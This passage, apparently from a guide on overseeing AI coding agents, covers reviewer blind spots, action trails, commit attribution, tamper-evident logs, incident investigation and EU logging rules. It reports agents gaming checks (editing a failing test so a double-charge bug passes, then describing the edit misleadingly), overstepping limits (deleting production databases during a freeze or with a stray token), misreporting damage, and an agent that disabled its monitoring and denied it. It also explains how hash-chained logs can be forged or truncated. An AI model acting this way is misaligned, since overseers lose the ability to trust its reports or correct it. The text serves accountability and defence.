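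The models may be better reviewers than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Only six clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of those. The models also described the fault in 111 of the 290 reviews in which they accepted a wrong change, so engineers should read an AI reviewer's comments even when it passes the change.

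Suggestions from AI reviewers also need checking. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of them, significantly less than the share they adopted from people. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people did.

### Why two models may share blind spots

Models learn from much of the same public code and text, so they tend to detect the same textbook faults. Two models can also miss the same fault because neither has information held only within the business. If both use the first agent's summary, they may also start from the same wrong assumption.

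A small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) fits this explanation. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but on bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In all five runs on one function, which estimated rates between known values, Claude criticized something else and declared the faulty method correct. Four models from three families also did worse on such bugs as the required knowledge became more specialized.

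Shen and colleagues' figures let us estimate how often two reviewers miss the same wrong changes. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their mistakes were independent, about 13 changes would have been missed by both, but the actual number was 21. Some of that overlap probably comes from changes that weren't clearly wrong.

AI reviewers from different companies also miss many of the same problems. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test on real pull requests in which four AI reviewers each found between 20.1% and 32.1% of the problems, and 41.5% together. Vaughan concludes that they find largely different things, but four independent reviewers with those scores would have found about 69% together. A second reviewer still helps, but it adds less than its own score suggests. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon,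 2026) tested combinations of model families on eight cases, which were too few to show a benefit.

Memory can also mislead an AI reviewer. Opus could often write Django's official fix from the problem description alone, which suggests that the fix was in its training data. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong changes where it recalled the whole fix and 27% where it recalled only part. Shen and colleagues think it may approve code that resembles the fix it remembers without checking whether the code works. The problems whose fixes it recalled in full may also have been harder to review, which could explain the difference.

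A team that uses two AI reviewers should therefore give them different evidence as well as different models. One reviewer can read the diff with the original request and the payment company's instructions, but without the first agent's summary. The other can run the acceptance tests and try to make the code charge a customer twice.

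## Recording what the agent and the engineer did

A reviewer who opens the payment-retry pull request can see that the agent edited a test, but not that the test had failed a minute earlier or that the agent changed it instead of its own code. Nobody can reliably work this out from the finished code, so a team that wants to know has to record the session while it happens.

### What version history leaves out

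Most teams keep their version history in a program called Git. It calculates each commit's ID from the contents of the files, the ID of the previous commit, the message, and the names of the people who wrote and saved the commit, so changing any of these produces a new ID.

Git takes the author's name from a setting on the computer, so an agent usually commits under the name of the engineer whose computer it uses. The commit looks the same whether the engineer thought about every line or read none of them. Git also doesn't record the instruction the agent was given, the files it read, the attempts it abandoned or the tests it ran. If an agent deletes customer records from a database, the Git history doesn't show it, because no file in the project changed.

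A pull request records comments, approvals and automated test results, but it usually begins after the agent has made most of its choices.

### The fields of an action trail

An action trail is a time-ordered record of what the person and the agent did. For coding work it needs nine fields:

| Field | What to record | Where to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who started the session, and whose permissions the agent used | The harness's login |
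| Agent and model | Exact versions, settings and available tools | The harness, at the start and after any change |
| Instruction | The full text, including later corrections and standing files such as AGENTS.md | The harness |
| Context | Every file, document and search result that the model received | The harness, just before each call to the model |
| Commands and results | The exact command, its output and whether it succeeded | The harness, as it runs the command |
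| Edits | The diff, and a fingerprint of the file before and after | The harness for the agent's edits, the editor for the engineer's |
| Checks | Which ones ran, on which version, with what result, and which ones someone skipped | The harness, and the server that runs the team's tests |
| Approvals | Who allowed an action, or which standing rule did | The harness for commands, the code-hosting site for reviews |
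| Time | When each action started and ended, by one clock | Every system involved |

The harness appears in almost every row because everything that goes to or from the model passes through it. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a small firm's blog, gives this as the main reason to record the trail in the harness. A company can also route its calls to the model through a gateway, a server between the two, which provides a useful second copy of the text but doesn't show whose permissions the agent used.

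Engineers often skip the context field because it is bulky, but it is the hardest field to rebuild later because search results and the agent's saved notes differ between sessions and then disappear. Darinor suggests saving the full context in separate storage and putting only its hash in the trail. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes, so anyone can later use it to confirm that the saved copy is the text the model received.

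Giving the agent its own account also helps. If the agent logs in to the database as the engineer, the database's records will show the engineer's name for both of them. With separate accounts, the audit trail can show that the agent acted and that the engineer had given it permission.

Some model providers don't reveal a model's reasoning, and Darinor recommends saving the inputs to each decision instead. Even when the reasoning is available, it is safer to check it against recorded events, such as a failed test and the edit that followed, because a model can give a sensible reason for an edit that had some other cause.

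The harness also doesn't record when an engineer edits a file by hand or pastes in code from a chat assistant in a browser. If it runs a script that the agent wrote, it records the command and the output but not necessarily everything the script did. Fingerprints reveal some of these gaps. If a file's fingerprint after one recorded edit doesn't match its fingerprint before the next, something changed the file in between.

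### A trail for the payment change

This is roughly what a trail for the payment-retry session would contain:

| Step | Time | Action | Result | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Engineer 07 starts session 7f3c: "retry the payment call when it times out" | Harness 3.2 starts model M7.1 | Engineer 07's login |
| 2 | 10:02:40 | Agent reads `checkout.py` and `test_checkout.py` | Two files, with fingerprints | Standing rule |
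| 3 | 10:03:05 | Agent runs all tests | 212 passed | Standing rule |
| 4 | 10:04:31 | Agent edits `checkout.py` | 6 lines added, 1 removed | Standing rule |
| 5 | 10:04:58 | Agent runs all tests | 211 passed; `test_lost_reply` failed with two charges instead of one | Standing rule |
| 6 | 10:05:46 | Agent edits `test_checkout.py` | 1 line added, 1 removed | Standing rule |
| 7 | 10:06:10 | Agent runs all tests | 212 passed | Standing rule |
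| 8 | 10:06:52 | Agent saves commit 4e1c09a and opens a pull request | No reviewer yet | Engineer 07, one click |

The double charge appears explicitly only in step 5, not in the diff or the agent's summary. Step 2 shows that the agent never opened the payment company's instructions, where it could have read about idempotency keys. The last column shows that no person approved the edit to the test. A standing rule let the agent edit any file in the project, so the team can fix the rule as well as the code. But the trail can't show whether the engineer read the diff before clicking in step 8.

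Real trails are similar but longer. syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel, publishes records of its AI runs. One step in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) includes the time (23:29 on 1 July 2026), the action's name, duration and arguments, and its complete result, which is a diff that the system had fetched to examine.

### Labels in commit messages

Few teams keep a full record, and many only add a label to the commit. Git lets people end a commit message with lines in a fixed format, called trailers, that other programs can read. The "Co-authored-by" trailer names a second author, and some coding agents add it by default with the model's name. "Assisted-by" names a tool without listing it as an author.

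The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tried the second approach in public. It originally asked contributors to name the agent and model, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner objected that this turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, said he would rather drop the requirement completely, but proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. By then, at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before accepting changes, according to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*.

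The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page includes the short form. It also forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by", the line contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The person who adds that line must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

On 8 October, about 30 kernel developers at their annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the "Assisted-by" requirement, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). A developer submitted the change to the documentation the next day. A week later, several prominent maintainers supported it but nobody had merged it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The rules on responsibility and "Signed-off-by" would stay. Maintainers still want to know how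 contributors made a change, and summit attendees suggested putting that in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the permanent history.

The label failed mainly because too few people used it. Of 18,533 changes in the development of Linux 7.3, only 1,884 (10%) carried it. One maintainer at the summit guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. If AI helped with only half of the changes, about 7,400 of the 16,600 unlabelled ones (44%) would have involved AI, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a missing label.

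An employer can avoid this problem by having the harness add the label automatically. But a label alone shows only that AI helped, not whether it wrote the payment code or corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. In the discussion that Corbet started, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a more informative label, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to write it.

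### Attribution line by line

Git has long had a command, `git blame`, that lists who last changed each line of a file. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, adds which agent did. According to Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production*, it works like this:

1. A coding agent runs the command `git ai checkpoint` whenever it writes code or changes a file.
2. When someone commits, Git AI saves a list that links each AI-written line to an agent, a model and a session.
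3. It stores the list in Git notes, which are attachments to a commit that don't change the commit's ID.
4. When someone later reorganizes the history, Git AI moves the attributions to the new commits.

In sample output from the Git AI extension, a line of code has "claude" and a session ID where `git blame` would normally show a person's name. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, and by January 2026 the extension could also save the prompts behind each line.

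Git AI relies on agents to report which code they wrote, rather than guessing from the code's style. This avoids false accusations, but code that an engineer pastes from a chat assistant will probably count as the engineer's own.

In January 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor published a draft of Agent Trace, a proposed common format for the same information. A record contains a file name, a range of lines and the commit they belong to. It labels the lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. The specification doesn't define where to store the records, so two tools that follow it may be unable to find each other's data.

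In September 2026 OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to work on Codex. They will build tools that show companies how well agents perform and whether they are worth the money, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarizes a report by The New Stack. Git AI's website now describes the company as part of OpenAI. Its tool also tracks code from Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and other competitors, so OpenAI now owns a tool that customers may use to decide whose agent causes the most rework. There is no evidence that OpenAI's ownership has affected how the tool attributes code. The extension is open source, so outsiders can inspect how it assigns lines, but employers should check that they can export their data before relying on it.

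### Transcripts and evidence records

A session transcript contains the whole conversation, including commands and their output. It is the best source for questions that nobody thought of in advance, but it quickly becomes too long to read. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software, told Zorz (2026, *Halo-record*) that the agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Reading one action a minute without a break would take about 12 days.

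A per-commit evidence record is a much shorter document for reviewers. For the payment change, it could contain:

```text
commit: 4e1c09a    files: 8b72f1d    session: 7f3c
request: "retry the payment call when it times out"
checks: all tests, 212 passed
skipped: none
existing tests edited: test_lost_reply (failed before the edit)
reviewer: none yet
```

The harness and the test server should fill in this record from their own data, because a record written by the agent would be only another summary. Most reviewers could go straight to the fault from the fifth line.

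### What survives when the history changes

Engineers often tidy their commits before merging them. Rebasing replays commits on top of newer code, cherry-picking copies a single commit to another version of the program, and squashing combines several commits into one. All three normally produce new commit IDs, so a record that refers to an old ID can lose its connection to the code.

| Method | Rebase or cherry-pick | Squash | Later edits by hand |
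|---|---|---|---|
| Commit label | Survives, because Git copies the message | Survives only if the combined message keeps it | Stays, even if people have since rewritten every line |
| Git AI | Git AI moves the attributions | Git AI merges them | Edited lines need a new attribution |
| Agent Trace | Depends on the tool that stores the records | Depends on the tool | Line numbers shift, so the tool has to update them |
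| Session transcript | Survives, but the link breaks if it uses only the old commit ID | The same | Missing, because they happened after the session |
| Evidence record | The team should rerun the checks, because the surrounding code may differ | Still valid if the files are exactly the same | No longer valid for the new version |

A session ID in the commit message makes most of these links more durable. For evidence records, it also helps to save Git's tree hash, which is calculated from the files alone. If someone squashes several commits without changing the final code, the hash stays the same, which shows that the test results still apply.

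Git AI is advertised as preserving attributions, but a team needs to test this on its own setup. Git doesn't share notes between computers by default, and many teams squash commits with a button on the code-hosting site, where an extension on the engineer's laptop isn't running. A team can make a small AI-written change, merge it in the usual way and check whether the attribution is still there. None of the methods helps if someone pastes a function into another project without saying where it came from.

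### Whether to name the AI in a commit

People who want AI named in commits mostly want to decide what to trust. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, uses the labels to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI, and argues that a note in a merge request would get lost, whereas programs can easily read a commit trailer. PeskyPotato also quotes another developer, who says that naming the tool shows over time which tools cause the most problems. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) criticizes the kernel's decision on similar grounds, because without labels it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a serious fault. LPAR also fears that hiding which parts AI wrote will make the kernel's license unenforceable in the United States, but admits that the courts haven't settled the question.

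One argument against crediting AI in commits is that a commit shows who is responsible for a change. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) compares a commit to the signature on a contract and documentation to a film's credits. The blog's author credits AI in documentation but bans such credits from commits, because the person who approves a change should own it "with no asterisk saying a model did the typing." Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, cares whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they used. He also worried that a compulsory label would scare people away from AI, because many are ashamed to admit using it. Naming the exact model can also be a problem because some contributors use unreleased models whose names may be secret, as the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o pointed out (quoted in Chehab, 2026).

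These objections are stronger for public projects than for employers. Labels in a company's private commit history don't give anyone free advertising, and the company can add them automatically so that honest engineers don't stand out. It makes sense for an employer to use "Assisted-by" with a session ID and name the person responsible on the author line. "Co-authored-by" is a poor choice for an agent because it suggests that the agent will be able to answer questions about the code next year.

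### A log that reveals changes

If the trail shows that somebody ignored a warning, that person may want to edit it. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it allows others to detect it. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function.

As a small example, the entries can be the numbers of tests that passed in the payment trail's three test runs: 212, 211 and 212. For a hash function simple enough to check by hand, we can divide the joined number by 97 and keep the remainder, starting from 00.

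| Entry | Tests passed | Joined number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 00212 | 18 |
| 2 | 211 | 18211 | 72 |
| 3 | 212 | 72212 | 44 |

Suppose someone hides the failed test by changing the second entry to 212. The joined number becomes 18212 and its hash 73, which doesn't match the stored 72. If they also replace 72 with 73, the third joined number becomes 73212 and its hash 74, which doesn't match the stored 44. To avoid a mismatch, they have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end.

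This toy function is easy to cheat, because changing 211 to 308 also gives 72. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash and is designed to make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same hash.

Kuan's program, halo-record, applies this method to AI agents. It writes each tool call, model call and approval as one line of a file, and anyone can check the chain without a password or the vendor's permission. But a valid chain can still mislead in several ways:

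If the harness never recorded the failed run, the log would contain only 212 and 212, with the hashes 18 and 73, and every check would still succeed. The checks would also succeed if an entry was false when it was recorded. The best defense is to compare the log with an independent record, such as the test server's own list of runs.

**A missing end.** Deleting the third entry leaves 212 and 211 with the hashes 18 and 72, which is still a valid chain.

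Someone who controls the whole file can rewrite it completely by changing 211 to 212 and storing 73 and 74 as the new hashes. The forged chain is as consistent as the original.

Keeping a copy of two numbers elsewhere solves the last two problems. Zorz describes a witness, an outside party that regularly saves the log's entry count and latest hash. In the example, the witness would hold "3 entries, 44", which matches neither the shortened log nor the rewritten one. A witness can't detect changes to entries added since its last copy, so an hourly copy leaves up to an hour of entries exposed. The witness also has to be independent, because a copy that a software vendor keeps for itself proves nothing to the vendor's customers. This argument is correct, although Kuan has an interest in it because he plans to fund halo-record by selling a witness service.

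The agent shouldn't be able to alter the log either. Darinor recommends giving the harness an account that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them, and keeping the log where the agent's tools can't reach it. For most employers this matters more than a hash chain, because it removes the easiest way to damage the record. The chain is worth adding if customers or investigators need to trust a log that the company keeps itself.

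### How long to keep it

An employer can't count on the AI provider to keep a copy. OpenAI's published default is to keep one for 30 days for companies that call its models directly, according to Darinor, and it has agreed to keep nothing for some customers. The faulty line in Firecrawl, from the study of public projects, took 42 days to repair, so under that default a team that began investigating only then would have found the provider's copy already deleted.

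A team can reasonably start by keeping full transcripts for six months, and the shorter trail and evidence records for as long as the code is in use. The six-month period is a judgement, and is twice the 90 days over which Mao and colleagues saw extra repairs accumulate in AI-written code. The team should be able to stop automatic deletion as soon as it suspects a serious fault. Each entry should also include the version of the log format, or nobody may be able to interpret it years later.

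### Secrets and personal data

Transcripts collect sensitive data that nobody meant to save. An agent that prints a settings file to find a bug may copy a password into the log, and one that examines a failed refund may copy a customer's name and address. The harness should remove such data before it writes the log entry.

Halo-record stores hashes and shortened summaries instead of the original values, and hides anything that matches common patterns for passwords and personal data. Pattern matching will catch most card numbers but will probably miss a customer's medical complaint in a support message. Hashing doesn't always hide a value either, since anyone can hash all 10,000 possible four-digit PINs and find the match. If a password gets into a log, the team should change the password, since deleting the entry won't help if someone has already read it.

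Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break the chain. The usual solution is to store the data separately with a long random number, and put only the hash of the two in the log. When the company has to delete the customer's data, it deletes the random number too. The chain stays valid, and the remaining hash can't be used to guess the data.

### Who can read it

A transcript also shows an engineer's wrong guesses and basic questions, and if managers can browse it freely, engineers will move those questions to tools the company doesn't record. Git AI's version for teams limits access, according to its *Changelog*. Engineers can see their own statistics and team leads can see their team's, but only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript.

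This is too strict when investigating a serious failure, because the engineer may be on leave or have left the company. A workable compromise is to let an investigator open a transcript for a stated reason, with a second person's approval, and to record that access in the log. Reviewers can usually work from the evidence record without the transcript.

### What storage costs

Text is cheap to store. Anthropic estimates that reading a week of an engineer's agent output would take 424 hours, which works out to about 8.5 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 34 megabytes a week, or less than 2 gigabytes a year.

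The context takes up more space, because the harness sends much of the same text again with every call to the model. If an engineer's agents make 1,000 calls a week, averaging 100,000 tokens each, saving all the context would take 400 megabytes a week, or about 21 gigabytes a year. A year of records for 100 engineers would take about 2,100 gigabytes and cost about $42 a month to store, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Saving each version of a file once and referring to it by its hash would greatly reduce the storage needed, although screenshots and large test outputs can increase it.

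The main expense in keeping these records is staff time. Someone has to set up redaction, decide on access requests, and test every few months that the team can still trace a line of code to the session that produced it.

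## Using the record to find causes and assign responsibility

Suppose a reviewer had skimmed the payment-retry change on a Tuesday and the shop had released it to every customer that afternoon. On Friday evening, the payment company's replies slowed down for 40 minutes, and the shop charged 310 customers twice and 45 customers three times. At an average order of $60, the shop has to refund $24,000 for the 400 extra charges (310 + 2 × 45).

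The shop needs to know how this failure happened, why its checks didn't prevent it, and who is accountable for it. An investigation can follow the same steps for almost any failure that involves an agent.

### Saving the records first

Stopping the harm comes first. The shop can switch off the retries in a minute without destroying evidence, but a larger repair might destroy some. On Replit, a platform where people build software with an agent, restoring an earlier version also reverts the "AI conversation context", according to a description quoted by the technology site The Stack. Anyone who restores first could lose the session they need to investigate.

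The investigator should be someone who didn't order, write or review the change. They stop automatic deletion and copy the session transcript, the action trail, the Git history, the pull request, the payment company's records and the harness's settings. People tend to forget the settings. If a colleague corrects a faulty rule on Saturday before the settings are copied, it may be impossible to show what the agent could do on Tuesday.

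It is also best to leave the agent's session alone, because new questions add text to the record and the agent may start repairing things. The investigator can instead question a copy of the session that can't run commands.

### Rebuilding the timeline

The investigator works backwards from the harm and converts the timestamps in every source to a common time. If the payment company records events in London time and the shop records them in New York time, a cause can appear to come after its effect. One event that both systems recorded, such as a particular payment, is enough to align the two sets of records.

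| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The platform lead lets agents edit any file in the project | Harness settings |
| Tuesday 10:02 | Engineer 07 gives the agent a one-line task | Action trail |
| Tuesday 10:04 | `test_lost_reply` fails with two charges instead of one | Action trail |
| Tuesday 10:05 | The agent edits the test | Action trail |
| Tuesday 10:06 | The agent opens a pull request | Action trail, code-hosting site |
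| Tuesday 10:41 | Engineer 12 approves it without a comment | Code-hosting site |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The shop releases the change to all customers at once | Release system |
| Friday 19:10–19:50 | The shop overcharges 355 customers | Payment company |
| Saturday 08:30 | The first complaint arrives | Support system |

Gaps belong in the timeline too. Here, nothing shows what engineer 12 did between opening the pull request and approving it.

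### Separating what the agent did from what it said

The agent wrote in its summary that it had "updated the lost-reply test for the new behavior", which makes the old test sound outdated. But the trail shows that the agent made this edit right after that test caught the double charge. It helps to list the agent's statements separately, and beside each one to write the recorded event that supports or contradicts it.

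An agent's later explanations need even more caution, because the wording of the question can influence the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened a safety-monitoring system and then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent's own account is therefore not enough to establish what it did.

### Finding who set the task, the permissions and the approval

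At least four people made decisions that mattered. Engineer 07 wrote a one-line instruction, the platform lead wrote the rule that let the agent edit tests, engineer 12 approved the change, and somebody chose to release it to everyone at once. The investigator finds out what each of them knew at the time and what else they could realistically have done.

All four should read the timeline and correct it before the investigator draws any conclusions, because they remember things that no system recorded. Engineer 12 might say that 31 changes were waiting that day and that a manager had asked for the queue to be cleared by evening. If the number matches the code-hosting site's records, the manager's request belongs in the timeline as well.

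### Changing the process

A useful finding leads to a specific change, with an owner and a date, that would have prevented or limited this failure. "Engineers should be more careful" is a common finding, but it doesn't lead to one. The shop could set the harness to block edits to existing tests until a person approves them, set an alarm for any order with two charges, and release payment changes to 5% of customers first. The limited release would have reduced the number of people overcharged that Friday from 355 to about 18.

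The shop should then test the new rules by giving the agent Tuesday's instruction again in a copy of Tuesday's project. It should do this several times because the agent may act differently each time. If the agent can't edit the old test, it may skip that test or replace it with a new one, so the rule has to cover those cases too.

### The same failure without a trail

An action trail matters more for deciding who was responsible than for finding the bug. Investigators can find the bug without it by running the old test on the new code and seeing two charges.

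| Question | With only Git and the pull request | With an action trail |
|---|---|---|
| Why did customers pay twice? | The retries carry no idempotency key | The same |
| Who weakened the test? | Apparently engineer 07, whose name is on the commit | The agent |
| Had the test caught the fault? | Not known, though rerunning it now shows that it could have | Yes, at 10:04:58 |
| Who allowed the edit? | Apparently engineer 07 | A standing rule, written by the platform lead |
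| Did the agent read the payment company's instructions? | Not known | No |
| Did engineer 07 read the diff? | Not known | Not known |
| Why did the agent change the test instead of its code? | Not known | Not known |

Without the trail, the evidence fits an engineer who saw a test fail and weakened it to hide the failure, and an engineer could be fired for that. The trail rules this out, but it doesn't clear engineer 07 completely. The agent saved the commit 42 seconds after its last test run. In that time, the engineer could have read the nine changed lines or clicked without reading any of them.

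### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry). The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the software. When a login detail didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete storage. A single command deleted the database in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

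The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In its reply (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), Railway agrees about the command and where the token came from but disputes two of Crane's other claims.

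Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to an update from Crane quoted by Tom's Hardware. An investigation that ended on Saturday would have recorded a permanent loss. Crane's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available that day, but early findings should be labelled provisional.

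They also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging couldn't have affected the production database. But none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of action, such as managing web addresses, so a narrower token for the production system might still have allowed the deletion.

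Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't read Railway's documentation, and had broken its safety rules. Crane presents this as a confession. Investigators could check the claim about the documentation against a list of the pages the agent opened, but they couldn't check the guess. The rule the agent quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands", and deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command. Anyone who accepted the confession without checking it would miss this gap in the rule.

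Crane's recommendations are more useful than the confession. Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the access tokens and the services themselves have to enforce the limits. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on its website, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the request. It has since extended the 48 hours to requests from programs. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma, which makes database software, took a similar approach and removed the reset command from its newest version.

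PocketOS could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent copy of its data somewhere else. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab emphasizes the agent's behavior and an outdated part of Railway's system. Each writer has a business to protect, and neither account includes the full session record.

### Agents that were wrong about the damage

A similar deletion had drawn wide attention in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. The agent reported that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company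 began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge an agent's report that a deletion couldn't be rolled back.

Agents can also report damage that never happened. In May 2026 a Railway customer complained that Railway's own agent had erased a database volume and created an empty one (danniel-porto, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both operations as "Discarded", meaning the system had never applied them. The bot is automated too, so the safest course was to check the database directly. A customer who believed the agent and restored an old backup could have overwritten good data.

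### Does a log make anyone accountable?

People often argue that AI-assisted work stays accountable as long as the company logs every action. Accountability means that a named person or body can be asked to explain an outcome and must answer for it. The PocketOS case partly supports this argument. Because the exact command was available, nobody had to argue about what had happened, and the two companies could move on to discussing tokens and backups. Railway changed its system within days. But Crane also had a large public audience, and a customer with the same log but no audience might have waited longer for a change.

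A log shows what was done but may not explain why. The reasons matter more when judging people than when fixing the agent's behavior. The shop can block edits to tests without learning why the agent made one. But to judge engineer 12 fairly, it needs to know whether the approval was careless, hurried or based on a misunderstanding, and it can only establish that by talking to the engineer. A team can record some of these reasons at the time by asking people to write a one-line explanation whenever they override a check.

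Somebody also has to read the log. Long sessions produce too many entries to read in full, so reviewers usually have to start with a search. Useful things to search for include a test that failed and then changed, a token that the task didn't call for, and any command that deletes data. If a team runs 200 sessions a week and the search picks out six, reviewing them for ten minutes each takes an hour. Unless that hour is part of someone's job, the team will probably read its logs only after a disaster.

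Whoever reads the record also needs the power to act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organizational chart proves that someone is overseeing their AI. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. Companies also often can't show that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. In the shop, an investigator who reports to the platform lead may hesitate to criticize the lead's rule. It is better for the investigator to report to someone senior to everyone in the timeline, and to be able to suspend an agent's permissions without asking first.

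### Blaming the nearest engineer

An accurate log can still lead a company to blame the wrong person. Engineer 07's name appears at the start of the session and beside the final click. The manager who asked for the review queue to be emptied never used the harness, so the log doesn't record that request, and a company looking for a quick explanation will find the engineer first.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility belongs with those who design, make and deploy such systems, not with workers. Their example also supports keeping better records, because without them the driver is the only visible cause.

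The best answer to the objection is therefore to record more of what managers and vendors decide. The trail should include the author of each standing rule, and the review system should record the length of each reviewer's queue. Engineers should be able to see the records of their own sessions and use them in their defense. A fair test is whether a competent colleague with the same information and workload might have done the same. If so, punishing the engineer won't prevent the next failure. But an engineer who switched off the logging or knowingly approved a double charge should answer for it.

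### Watching staff

Action trails also record when people work, how often they ask for help and how long they take to reply to an agent. It would be a mistake for an employer that collects them for safety to use them to rank its engineers, though it may be tempted to. Engineer 07 would look very productive in the payment session, which took under five minutes from instruction to pull request. Ten more minutes on acceptance tests would have made the session three times as long but could have saved the shop $24,000 in refunds.

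Employers can help protect engineers by restricting access to transcripts and logging every use of them, but they can usually change their own rules whenever they like. An agreement with staff representatives that prohibits using the record to decide pay, ranking or dismissal gives engineers better protection. It could make an exception for investigations of serious misconduct, provided the engineer sees the evidence.

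In the EU, an employer that uses AI to analyze these logs may also take on new legal duties. An AI system may count as high-risk if it heavily influences how a company evaluates its workers, even when a manager makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker notes.

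### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. The table summarizes the Act's *Article 12*, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

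| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | In practice, the provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

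Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't prescribe anything like the nine fields of an action trail. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Companies can't yet rely on official technical standards for most of the details either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one of the Act's planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

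The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The new dates also apply to the hiring tools discussed earlier. A system in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

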